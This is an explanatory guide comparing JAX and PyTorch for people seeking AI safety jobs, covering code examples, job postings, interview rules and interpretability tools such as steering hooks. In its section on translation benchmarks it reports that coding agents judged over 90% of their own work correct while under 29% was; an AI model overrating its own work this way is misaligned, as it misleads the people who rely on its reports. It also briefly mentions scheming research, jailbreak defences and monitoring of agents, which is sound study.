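# JAX or PyTorch: which to learn first for safety roles at AI labs

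## How PyTorch and JAX work, and what carries over between them

Researchers write most frontier AI code in PyTorch or JAX, two software frameworks for building neural networks. Both frameworks do array arithmetic, run it on accelerator chips, and compute gradients, which measure how a model's error changes as each of its parameters changes. Facebook (now Meta) started PyTorch, and the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has run it since 2022. Google develops JAX. Google DeepMind builds on JAX, while most public tools for safety research run on PyTorch, so people preparing for safety roles at AI labs often ask which to learn first. How much the choice matters depends largely on how much of one framework a person can reuse in the other.

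PyTorch and JAX developed around different hardware. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia, the market leader, supplies CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs. Google designs a separate AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). JAX runs on both kinds of chip through XLA, a compiler that turns a whole sequence of array operations into machine code. PyTorch developed mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, though it can also run on TPUs. Inside Google, JAX is replacing TensorFlow, the company's earlier framework. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most new development there uses JAX and that thousands of older models have yet to be moved.

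### One training step in each framework

For example, a model with one parameter w might predict w·x. If w = 2, x = 3 and the correct answer is 5, the prediction is 6 and the squared error, or loss, is (6 − 5)² = 1. The derivative of (w·x − 5)² with respect to w is 2x(w·x − 5), which here is 2 · 3 · 1 = 6. Gradient descent multiplies this derivative, the gradient, by a learning rate and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new w is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, the prediction drops to 4.2 and the loss drops to 0.64.

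In PyTorch the step looks like this:

```python
import torch

w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
loss = (w * 3.0 - 5.0) ** 2     # 1.0
loss.backward()                 # stores 6.0 in w.grad
with torch.no_grad():
    w -= 0.1 * w.grad           # w is now 1.4
w.grad = None                   # clear before the next step
```

The `requires_grad` flag makes PyTorch record each operation on w as it runs. `backward()` then works through that record in reverse and adds the gradient to whatever is already in `w.grad`. This is useful for spreading one large batch over several passes, but it's a common source of bugs when you forget to clear `w.grad`. A second forward and backward pass at w = 2, without clearing, makes `w.grad` 12 instead of 6. Forgetting to clear it after the update is worse. At w = 1.4 the true gradient is −4.8, but the stored value becomes 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. That has the wrong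 sign, so the next step moves w further from the right answer, and PyTorch gives no error message.

The same step in JAX:

```python
import jax

def loss_fn(w, x, target):
    return (w * x - target) ** 2

loss, g = jax.value_and_grad(loss_fn)(2.0, 3.0, 5.0)   # 1.0, 6.0
w = 2.0 - 0.1 * g                                      # 1.4
```

Here `value_and_grad` takes a function and returns a new one that computes both the loss and the gradient. JAX stores nothing between calls, so a second call returns 6 again and there is nothing to clear. In *The PyTorch developer's guide to JAX fundamentals*, Siddiqui (2025) calls this perhaps the biggest difference between the two and notes that the underlying calculation is identical.

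### What a PyTorch user has to relearn

Most of what is new in JAX follows from the requirement that the functions it transforms should be pure. A pure function's output depends only on its arguments, and it changes nothing outside itself. A PyTorch model is an object that holds its own weights, which training updates in place. In plain JAX, the weights are stored outside the model, usually in a nested dictionary, and the training step takes the old dictionary and returns a new one.

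The same rule applies to arrays. A JAX array can't be changed after it is created, so the ordinary assignment `x[0] = 10` raises an error. The JAX equivalent, `x.at[0].set(10)`, returns an altered copy.

Random numbers need more care in JAX than in PyTorch. PyTorch keeps a hidden global state that advances with every draw, whereas JAX requires the programmer to pass a key. JAX's *Quickstart* draws twice from a normal distribution with the same key and gets 0.07520543 both times. To get new numbers, the programmer has to split the key and use each resulting key once. Reusing a key doesn't cause an error, so an experiment can run with two identical samples that were supposed to be independent.

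The hardest adjustment is compilation. By default, JAX runs operations one at a time, much as PyTorch does, which is called eager execution. To compile a function, the programmer wraps it in `jax.jit`. On the first call, JAX runs the Python code once with tracers in place of the real arrays. Tracers carry a shape and a number type but no values, as JAX's *Key concepts* explains. JAX records the operations applied to the tracers and gives the record to XLA, which compiles it. Later calls with inputs of the same shape and type skip the Python and run the compiled version.

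This one mechanism accounts for several surprises. Consider a loss that penalises only overshooting:

```python
@jax.jit
def overshoot_loss(w, x, target):
    error = w * x - target
    print(error)              # shows a tracer, on the first call only
    if error > 0:             # fails: error has no value yet
        return error ** 2
    return 0.0
```

Python cannot decide which branch to take, because `error` depends on arguments whose values are not known during tracing. JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* shows the resulting `TracerBoolConversionError`. Either `jnp.where(error > 0, error ** 2, 0.0)` or `jax.lax.cond` avoids the error. `jax.lax.cond` takes the two branches as functions, and JAX traces both but normally executes only one. An `if` that tests an array's shape works as usual, since the shape is known during tracing. Selecting the negative elements of an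 array with `x[x < 0]` fails under `jit` because the size of the result depends on the data, and XLA needs every size in advance.

Once the `if` is removed, the `print` line runs during tracing and runs again only when a new shape forces a new trace. It also prints a description of a tracer instead of the number a PyTorch user would expect. `jax.debug.print` shows the real values on every call, and turning `jit` off with a setting brings back ordinary Python debugging but makes the code slower. PyTorch is easier to inspect in this sense, which matters for research that reads a model's intermediate values.

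Two other JAX features are more of a gain than a burden. `vmap` takes a function written for one example and produces a version for a whole batch. Applied to the gradient of the toy loss, it gives one gradient per example:

```python
xs, targets = jax.numpy.array([3.0, 1.0]), jax.numpy.array([5.0, 5.0])
jax.vmap(jax.grad(loss_fn), in_axes=(None, 0, 0))(2.0, xs, targets)
# [6., -6.]
```

The gradients for these two examples point in opposite directions and average to zero. An ordinary training step would give only that average, while `vmap` gives the gradient for each example. `vmap` is also fast. In the quickstart's test, multiplying a matrix by ten vectors took 436 microseconds with a Python loop and 44 with `vmap`, although only the `vmap` version used `jit`.

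The other feature is sharding, which splits an array across chips. To shard a weight matrix with 8,192 columns across eight chips, the programmer marks the column dimension as split. Each chip then holds 1,024 columns, and the compiler works out what the chips must send each other. According to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*, such annotations are all that scaling requires in most cases. PyTorch users more often wrap the model in a class that manages the distribution. Few people learning either framework at home have eight chips, so most will learn this skill on the job.

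A newcomer can miss some smaller differences because the code still runs. JAX AI Stack's *JAX for PyTorch users* covers most of those below.

| | PyTorch | JAX |
|---|---|---|
| Default whole-number type | 64-bit | 32-bit |
| Where a new array goes by default | main processor | GPU or TPU, if there is one |
| Reading element 11 of a ten-element array | error | the last element |
| Usual order of image dimensions | channels first | channels last |

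Reading past the end of an array is the worst of these, because an indexing mistake that would stop a PyTorch run immediately can let a JAX run continue training on the wrong data.

### What carries over unchanged

Set against that list is everything the two frameworks share, which is most of what a research engineer knows:

- Tensor shapes. An attention layer multiplies arrays of matching sizes in either framework, and working out why two of them do not fit is the same exercise.
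- Automatic differentiation. The chain rule gives 6 in both versions of the worked step, and somebody who understands why will not be confused by where the number ends up.
- The transformer architecture, from the token embeddings through attention to the output probabilities.
- Optimisers. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, follows the same formula in PyTorch and in Optax, the optimiser library that most JAX users install alongside it.
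- Experiment design: baselines, controls, held-out data, repeated runs with different random seeds.
- Most debugging of training runs. A learning rate that is too high, mislabelled data or a test set that has leaked into training produces the same symptoms and needs the same cure.

Some PyTorch code can even be reused with JAX. Siddiqui and the JAX AI Stack tutorial both use PyTorch's data loader to feed their JAX models, with a small function that converts each batch to NumPy arrays.

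### How the gap has narrowed

PyTorch's `torch.func` module, which JAX AI Stack credits to the influence of JAX's design, offers `grad` and `vmap` as transformations of functions. `torch.func.grad(loss_fn)(torch.tensor(2.0), 3.0, 5.0)` returns 6 without setting any `.grad`, so a PyTorch user can practise JAX's approach of transforming functions without installing JAX. PyTorch also has a compiler, `torch.compile`. *Analyzing Compilation and Parallelization Strategies in JAX and PyTorch*, a student project outline from the University of Cambridge, divides it into Dynamo, which captures operations from running Python code, and Inductor, which generates fast machine code for them. `torch.compile` is more permissive than `jax.jit`. When an `if` depends on data, Dynamo by default splits the program there, runs the test in ordinary Python and compiles the pieces on either side.

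JAX, in turn, has moved closer to PyTorch's style through Flax, Google's neural-network library for JAX. Flax's current interface, NNX, lets a programmer define a model as a Python class whose layers hold their own weights, and its optimiser updates those weights in place. An NNX training loop differs from the PyTorch version in a handful of lines, mainly the explicit random key and the gradients passed by hand to the optimiser. Siddiqui recommends NNX for new users but warns that the older interface, Linen, is still widely used, including in MaxText, Google's open code for training language models. Linen keeps the weights outside the model, so someone joining an established JAX project may still encounter the purely functional style.

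JAX still traces NNX models when it compiles them with `jit`. In Siddiqui's example, adding `jit` to an NNX model cut the time for 500 passes through a small dataset from 6.25 minutes to 1.8 on an older GPU. This compares JAX with and without compilation, not JAX with PyTorch, but it explains why all serious JAX projects use `jit` and why its restrictions are worth learning early.

### What switching costs

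There seems to be no study of how long PyTorch users take to learn JAX, or the reverse, so the estimates here are untested and based on the design of the two frameworks. Someone who can already train and debug a transformer in PyTorch has a short list of new rules to learn, and a few weeks of regular practice should be enough to write ordinary JAX. Becoming fluent in a large sharded codebase would take longer, though a good part of that time would go to learning the codebase rather than the framework. A complete beginner would need much longer with either framework, because they would also have to learn the material the two share.

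The closest human measurements come from rewriting TensorFlow code in JAX. Nikolov and colleagues recorded how long Google's experts took to move two production models. The smaller took about 16 hours by hand, against 2 hours when an AI system produced a draft for the expert to review and repair. The larger took about 32 hours by hand and 5 with the draft. The sample is only two models, and the people involved were already experts. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) gives the same speed-up but describes several months of engineering shrinking to a few weeks, which must refer to bigger jobs than the two with published timings. The paper also mentions a "debugging tax" on developers who move to the stateless style, often because a model had come to depend on quirks of its old framework. It doesn't quantify this extra debugging, which is the part of the move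 a learner would feel most.

AI systems now do much of the translation from PyTorch to JAX, and how well they do it has changed quickly. In *Learning Bug Context for PyTorch-to-JAX Translation with LLMs* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2025), two professional developers repaired JAX translations of 20 short PyTorch exercises. GPT-4o-mini's translations needed 163 fixes and those of the stronger GPT-4o needed 61, though both models are long out of date. In one typical mistake, a layer's weight matrix had the shape 10 × 784, as PyTorch would store it, where the JAX code needed 784 × 10. A person moving from PyTorch to JAX could easily make the same mistake.

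By mid-2026 the results for single components were far better, provided that the system could check its work. Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, had an agent run the original PyTorch module first and save its weights, inputs and outputs. The agent then wrote a JAX version, loaded the same weights, and revised the code until its outputs agreed to within 10⁻⁷. This worked for 10 of 11 neural-network modules. A plain request for a translation worked for one, and detailed instructions with a debugging loop, but without the worked examples and saved outputs, for three. On ten whole repositories, with light human guidance, four translations matched the original completely, while DETR, an object-detection model from Facebook's researchers, reached only 57%. The team blames much of the difficulty on differing defaults,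 among them padding, the order of image dimensions and numerical precision. (JAX arrays are 32-bit by default, like PyTorch's, but TPUs round the inputs to matrix multiplication more coarsely unless told otherwise.)

Whole projects remain harder to translate from PyTorch to JAX. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 63 projects, 45 for training models and 18 for serving them to users. It graded the JAX code on a machine without PyTorch, so that no agent could pass by calling the original code. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a reference solution earned 0.980. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the best of twenty off-the-shelf combinations of agent and model, OpenCode running Claude Opus 5, earned 0.676. A purpose-built harness that had the agent compare its work against the running PyTorch code raised the score of Opus 5 in Claude Code from 0.649 to 0.723.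 Newer agents may soon beat these scores.

The kind of error teaches a learner more than the score does. In an analysis of 355 attempts at the training tasks by eight systems, Feng and colleagues found that every system judged more than 90% of its own work correct, but no system got more than 29% right. Usually the code ran and had the right structure but computed the wrong thing. In one project, the original code reported two separate losses, 12.49 for the model's raw predictions and 0.245 for the preference-training objective, while the translation returned 0.245 for both, an error that a quick test would have missed. Agents have made JAX much easier to write for somebody who thinks in PyTorch, but that person still needs to know enough of both frameworks to run both versions on the same weights and inputs and find the first layer where the outputs differ.

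## What safety teams ask for in job postings and interviews

Of twenty safety postings that were online in 2026, none requires one particular framework, and nine don't name any. Applicants commonly believe that Google DeepMind wants JAX, while OpenAI and Anthropic want PyTorch. Google DeepMind's general research postings give this some support. For example, *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* lists experience with JAX and with TPUs or GPUs as a preferred qualification.

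### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interest in JAX varies by team. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted for London on 23 July, the team asks for three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, plus experience working with research teams. It prefers people who have done safety research and trained large models, but names no framework or programming language. Google DeepMind reposted the job for its US offices on 14 August. In April, it advertised for an engineer in the same team's Loss of Control group, which builds monitoring for AI agents that might pursue goals nobody gave them. That job requires five years of engineering experience, including Python,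 but no particular framework.

Both postings that favour JAX come from a different group, Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team. The first, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), was posted on 25 April and is for an engineer to build defences against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It requires at least five years of software development in any language. One of its six preferred qualifications combines skill with AI coding agents and experience with TPUs and JAX. DeepMind (2026) advertised the same role in London in June. The second posting, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, lists JAX last among seven advantages. It requires a PhD or equivalent experience, and a substantial record in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

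The Gemini Safety team may mention JAX because the team's defences have to run in Google's production systems. However, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team also puts some of its methods into production, so the difference could reflect who wrote the postings.

Only one Google DeepMind safety posting requires framework experience, and any major framework counts. *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind*, posted on 18 May 2026, is for an engineer to protect models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Applicants need three years with frameworks "such as JAX, PyTorch, or TensorFlow", so three years of PyTorch would be enough. They also need eight years in machine-learning engineering or large software systems, which will rule out far more people than the framework requirement.

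### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's postings show little sign that it prefers PyTorch to JAX. Its interpretability team tries to explain how models work from their weights and activations, the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. The team's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* posting seeks engineers to build systems that extract Claude's activations and change them partway through a run. It lists hands-on experience with either PyTorch and CUDA on GPUs or JAX and XLA on TPUs as a plus. The corresponding list in the 2024 version included PyTorch but not JAX, so advice based on Anthropic's older postings may be out of date. A non-safety posting for engineers who train Anthropic's models also treats the two as alternatives.

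The interpretability team asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software, the ability to work productively in Python, and a habit of learning unfamiliar systems quickly. A strong engineer who knows only one framework would fit that description.

Anthropic's job posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* doesn't mention a framework. The team conducts all its interviews for the role in Python, and it values experience with language models, reinforcement learning and large shared codebases. Some of the sample projects in the posting, such as writing scripts that generate test questions for a model, need little more than Python and access to the model. Others, such as training a model to subvert safety techniques, require a framework.

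The Anthropic Fellows programme is the easiest of these routes for a newcomer. Anthropic (2026) pays fellows $3,850 a week in the US to do four months of research, and provides about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Applicants need to be fluent in Python. Fellows mostly use outside infrastructure, such as open models and public APIs for commercial ones, so the framework Anthropic uses internally matters little for their projects. Anthropic listed experience with deep-learning frameworks as a plus in an earlier 2026 version of the posting, without naming one, but removed that line from the July version.

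Anthropic says that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts of its Fellows Program received a full-time offer. USC Viterbi's September notice for the cohort starting in January 2027, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), says that engineering students need strong Python but no previous machine-learning experience. They can therefore apply without knowing JAX or PyTorch, though a project on the internals of an open model would soon require one of them, most likely PyTorch.

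OpenAI leans slightly towards PyTorch. Its *Researcher, Alignment* posting, still online in November, gives PyTorch as an example of the large-scale systems an applicant should be able to design and optimise. Its *Researcher, Alignment Science* posting gives PyTorch as an example of a modern framework. But its *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* posting, for people who try to make models safer during their initial training, lists "PyTorch/JAX" among its examples of useful tools.

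OpenAI's other four safety postings name no framework:

- OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to strong researchers and engineers with no safety background.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* is for work on whether a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) reveals misbehaviour.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* is for building systems that supervise AI agents.
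- OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* asks for at least four years of research engineering and for "Python or similar languages".

### Employers outside the labs

Government institutes and nonprofits hire for similar work, and their postings lean further towards PyTorch. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives PyTorch as its example framework in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a posting for a team that studies whether AI evaluations can still be trusted. Scientists may instead offer experience with Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models. The institute requires both engineers and scientists to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work. Its *Misuse Red Team* posting, which had a deadline of 30 September, repeats the wording about PyTorch and Inspect. A more general posting from the institute, *Research Engineer*,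 requires practical framework experience and gives PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX as examples.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while working against them. In its posting for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, the company names no framework, but it tells applicants that all its software is in Python and values experience training language models with reinforcement learning. For its *Research Engineer* role, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, prefers experience with "common ML frameworks like PyTorch or TensorFlow", but it also encourages strong software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply.

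### The postings side by side

In the table, "example" means the employer named the framework to illustrate a broader skill. For undated postings, the table gives a month when the posting was online, if known.

| Employer | Role or team | Date in 2026 | Framework named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | 23 July | none | – |
| DeepMind | Frontier Safety Loss of Control | 17 April | none | – |
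| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Mitigations | 25 April | JAX | preferred |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety | online in May | JAX | preferred |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility Engineering | 18 May | JAX, PyTorch or TensorFlow | required, as examples |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | online in April | PyTorch or JAX | preferred |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | online in March | none | – |
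| Anthropic | Fellows, AI Safety | 7 July | none | – |
| OpenAI | Alignment | online in November | PyTorch | example |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | online in June | PyTorch | example |
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | online in June | PyTorch or JAX | example |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | online in September | none | – |
| OpenAI | CoT Monitorability | online in August | none | – |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Mitigations | online in August | none | – |
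| OpenAI | Alignment Oversight | online in June | none | – |
| AI Security Institute | Model Transparency | deadline 7 June | PyTorch | required, as an example |
| AI Security Institute | Misuse Red Team | deadline 30 September | PyTorch | example |
| AI Security Institute | Research Engineer | online in April | PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | required, as examples |
| Apollo Research | Science of Scheming | undated | none | – |
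| FAR.AI | Research Engineer | online in March | PyTorch or TensorFlow | preferred, as examples |

Two of Google DeepMind's five safety postings mention JAX but not PyTorch, and two of OpenAI's seven mention PyTorch but not JAX. Each of Anthropic's three mentions both frameworks or neither. People are roughly right that Google DeepMind leans towards JAX and OpenAI towards PyTorch, but they greatly overstate how much the two labs care.

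These counts are only a rough guide because they come from just twenty postings, with more from OpenAI than from any other employer. A couple of new postings could change the counts for any one lab. Postings also list skills that employers would like but don't always require. Anthropic tells Alignment Science applicants that they don't need every skill the job involves, and the AI Security Institute encourages people who are unsure whether they qualify to apply anyway. None of the postings shows who got the job. A preference for JAX might decide between two otherwise equal candidates at Google DeepMind, or it might never come up.

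The nine postings that name no framework are also ambiguous. The employer may not mind which one people know, or may assume that any serious applicant knows at least one. For CoT Monitorability and Alignment Oversight, OpenAI wants strong hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, which is hard to get without using a framework. So when a posting names no framework, applicants can worry less about which one to learn, but they still have reason to learn one.

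### What the interviews test

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes recruitment for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads. Candidates may use coding agents without limit in every engineering interview, and the team expects most candidates who don't to fail. Farquhar and Shah still want researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but they mostly care how productive a person will be with strong agents. They don't mention PyTorch or JAX.

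Applicants start by sending a CV and, ideally, a short note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join. A person reads the note, and the team asks for blunt language rather than corporate phrasing. Next comes a short screening interview, designed so that heavy practice helps little. It has no LeetCode, the timed algorithm puzzles common in technology company interviews. A fairly small number of candidates then do about four remote interviews on a range of topics, and very few go on to meet individual teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Besides technical ability, the team looks for initiative, teamwork and a belief that AGI might arrive soon and could threaten humanity.

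Under these rules, remembering a framework's syntax matters much less than it used to, because a candidate who forgets how to write a JAX training step can ask an agent for one. Knowing whether the result is right matters more. Suppose the task is to detect dishonest answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. An agent might write it quickly in either framework and report 95% accuracy. But if 950 of the 1,000 test answers are honest, a probe that labels every answer honest also scores 95% while catching none of the 50 dishonest ones. Spotting this requires understanding how to evaluate a classifier, not knowing either framework.

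Other mistakes are visible only in the code, as when an agent takes activations from the wrong layer or reuses a random key in JAX. A candidate has to read the framework well enough to notice them and can't rely on the agent, since the agents that Feng and colleagues tested greatly overrated their own translations. Agents therefore make it less valuable to write a framework's code from memory, but they reduce the value of reading it by less.

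In *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, another employer, Elicit, describes rejecting candidates who accept every suggestion from an agent without reviewing the changes. Its interviewers were also surprised by how many people have the agent start writing code before they have planned an approach. The habits of planning and reviewing carry over between PyTorch and JAX.

Anthropic has nearly the opposite rule. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to prepare with Claude, but tells them to do take-home tests and live interviews without it unless told otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including one on the candidate's values. Someone who has learned to program mainly by directing agents could do well at Google DeepMind and struggle at Anthropic. The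 Alignment Science team uses Python in all its interviews, so candidates for that role would benefit from practising it unaided.

OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. Its expectations about AI tools "vary by interview", according to its interview guide as quoted in *OpenAI Coding Interview 2026* by Educative, a company that sells programming courses. The formats include coding with an interviewer, take-home projects and technical tests, so candidates should ask about the rules for each round.

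Smaller employers often test people on work close to the job. Apollo Research sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews and a final one with its chief executive. It has no LeetCode-style rounds and suggests preparing by building tests of AI agents in Inspect. FAR.AI uses a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid work trial of up to a week. A trial that long would probably reveal more about how well someone knows a framework than a short interview could. FAR.AI's engineers can contribute to PyTorch and to Hugging Face's model libraries as part of the job, so a candidate who knew only JAX might spend much of the trial learning PyTorch.

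## What safety tools, courses and lab hardware run on

Most public interpretability tools need PyTorch, partly because it lets researchers read or change a model's activations in a few lines, without editing the model's own code. Researchers read activations to train a probe for dishonest answers, for instance, or change them to see how the model's output changes.

### Steering a model in PyTorch and JAX

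Steering is a simple way of changing a model's activations. To make a language model more honest, a researcher might average one layer's activations over honest answers and subtract the average over dishonest ones to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the same layer's output while the model answers new questions should make the answers more honest, though it often works less well than hoped.

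PyTorch users do this with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer runs. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the layer's output. In this toy model, the first layer passes its input along unchanged and the second adds up the two numbers it receives:

```python
import torch

layer1 = torch.nn.Identity()
layer2 = torch.nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False)
torch.nn.init.ones_(layer2.weight)
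model = torch.nn.Sequential(layer1, layer2)

x = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])
steer = torch.tensor([3.0, 0.0])

def add_vector(module, inputs, output):
    return output + steer

model(x)                                          # 3.0
handle = layer1.register_forward_hook(add_vector)
model(x)                                          # 6.0
handle.remove()                                   # back to normal
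```

The method doesn't change the model's definition, so it also works on a model with billions of parameters that somebody else wrote. The main risk is forgetting the last line, because the model then stays steered in every later experiment.

A plain JAX model is a function, with no layer objects for a hook to attach to. Compiling it adds a second obstacle. The compiled program returns only its declared outputs, and XLA may merge neighbouring steps so that the intermediate array never exists in memory. The programmer therefore makes the steering vector an input and the activations an output:

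```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

@jax.jit
def model(x, steer):
    hidden = x + steer             # layer 1, plus the vector
    return hidden.sum(), hidden    # return hidden in order to read it

x = jnp.array([1.0, 2.0])
model(x, jnp.zeros(2))             # 3.0 and [1., 2.]
model(x, jnp.array([3.0, 0.0]))    # 6.0 and [4., 2.]
```

Appending `hidden` to a list outside the function would store only a tracer, and JAX raises an error when later code tries to use it.

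This is easy in a two-line model, but in a large codebase the extra input and output may have to pass through every function between the caller and the layer. JAX's libraries can shorten the work. For example, Flax's older interface, Linen, has `intercept_methods`, which changes a layer's output much as a hook does. PyTorch also loses some of its advantage under `torch.compile`, since a hook added after compilation may not run. So JAX can do the same research, but the first experiment is quicker in PyTorch, and most of the people who built public tools started with PyTorch.

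### Interpretability tools and the models they open

Neel Nanda, who later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, created TransformerLens in 2022. This PyTorch library gives researchers named points inside a language model where they can read or change activations. For its original class, HookedTransformer, the maintainers had to rewrite every supported model inside the library. Interpretability code then worked the same way on all of them, but the maintainers had to do more rewriting for each new model design, and any difference from the original model could cause bugs.

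Version 3 instead uses a new class, TransformerBridge, which wraps existing models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and supports thousands of them. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, HookedTransformer code will keep working throughout version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove the class in the next major version. Many tutorials still use HookedTransformer, so a learner will probably see both. The project has had a new primary maintainer since February 2026.

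The other widely used library, nnsight, works with any PyTorch model. The researcher opens a block of code with `model.trace(...)` and writes ordinary Python inside it, as if a layer's output were already available. nnsight then runs those lines at the right moments as the model computes. With one setting changed, code that runs on a laptop can also run on a much larger model hosted by the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research computing service. The *nnsight* page on DepScope, a package tracker, showed version 0.6.3 in March 2026.

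Newer tools are designed for speed on very large models, and they also build on PyTorch. *vLLM-Lens* adds interpretability to vLLM, a PyTorch-based engine for serving models quickly. It can split a model across many GPUs and plugs into Inspect, the testing toolkit that several employers look for. Its developers say that nnsight's own vLLM version lacks some of these features and is hard to debug, though they are describing a competitor. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has built a similar tool, interp-engine, with 34 standard points for reading and writing activations. Ordinary vLLM offers only the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

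All these tools depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because researchers outside a lab can't attach a hook to Claude or Gemini. Hugging Face distributes most of these models. JAX can load the weight files as easily as PyTorch can, since they are arrays. The bigger problem for JAX users is getting the code that turns those arrays into a working model. Hugging Face's Transformers library once had JAX versions of many models, but version 5, released at the end of 2025, made PyTorch its only framework. A JAX user now has to find or write another implementation of a new model, then check that its outputs match the original's.

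PyTorch's share of research projects is above 90%, according to its 2026 conference slides. The figure comes from the framework's promoters, but the interpretability tools give no reason to think it is far off.

JAX has fewer tools of this kind. The best known is Penzai, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. It represents a model as a tree of parts that a researcher can print, search and edit, so inserting a steering step after one layer is easy even in JAX. It comes with versions of a few open model families, including Gemma and Llama, while TransformerLens covers thousands of models. Anyone starting a project with Penzai should first check that it supports their model and still receives updates.

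Google DeepMind caters to PyTorch users when it publishes interpretability work. Its Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. The company distributes them through Hugging Face, and its tutorial for the original 2024 release loads them into a PyTorch module and collects Gemma's activations with forward hooks. The original files hold NumPy arrays, so JAX users can read them too but have to write more of the surrounding code. Neuronpedia featured the second version, Gemma Scope 2, in January 2026 alongside SAELens, a PyTorch library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. These releases show that Google DeepMind expects outside researchers to use PyTorch, but not which framework its own researchers use on Gemini.

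### The ARENA course

The best-known course for safety research engineers also teaches PyTorch. Callum McDougall created ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs as a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London and publishes all its exercises free online. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, describes its five chapters as they stood in August:

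| Chapter | Exercise sets | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | 6 | PyTorch basics, image networks, optimisation, writing automatic differentiation from scratch |
| 1. Transformer interpretability | 12 | building a transformer, probes, steering, sparse autoencoders |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 5 | learning from rewards, including human feedback |
| 3. Evaluations of language models | 5 | designing tests, using Inspect, testing agents |
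| 4. Alignment science | 5 | reproducing and explaining misaligned behaviour, building agents that investigate other models |

The framework matters most in the first three chapters. Much of the evaluation chapter consists of sending questions to a model and grading its answers, which needs little PyTorch. In one exercise in the last chapter, learners work out why a steering experiment failed.

Kaieda studied alone and struggled more with tensor shapes than with the mathematics, particularly when the code rearranged multidimensional arrays. Somebody learning JAX would have had the same trouble, so ARENA's chapter on fundamentals would help a future JAX user too. But switching the exercises to JAX would mean replacing TransformerLens and rewriting much of the code, which is a lot of work for a beginner.

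The course's alumni page, as Kaieda summarises it, lists people who went on to Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and others who joined research fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs. ARENA's organisers also mention engineers at Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. At least one person has therefore joined Google DeepMind after taking a PyTorch course. The alumni page is weaker evidence that the course got them the job, because such pages show successes and the bootcamp selects about 30 people from its applicants.

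### What researchers use inside the labs

Even Google DeepMind does some safety research on outside tools. While recruiting for its AGI Safety and Alignment Team in early 2025, Shah conceded that experiments on models small enough for a single GPU would go faster on external infrastructure than on Google's. The team aims to use external infrastructure for these experiments, at least while it checks whether an idea is promising. Shah didn't name a framework, but outside Google, small experiments on open models nearly always use PyTorch.

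Shah also said this covers only part of the job. Google's systems make small experiments harder than necessary but make some otherwise impossible ones feasible, so the team prefers research that needs a lot of computing power or access to the best models. A project might start in PyTorch on one GPU and move to Google's own code once it looked worth scaling up. A new hire would then need to learn that code, with help from a small engineering group that supports the team's researchers. Shah's statement is nearly two years old, and coding agents have since made it easier to move a project between frameworks.

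Anthropic uses a wider mix of hardware. It announced in October 2025 that it uses Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic serves Claude to customers on second- and third-generation Trainium chips. Anthropic also uses them for reinforcement-learning rollouts, in which a model produces the attempts that training then rewards or penalises.

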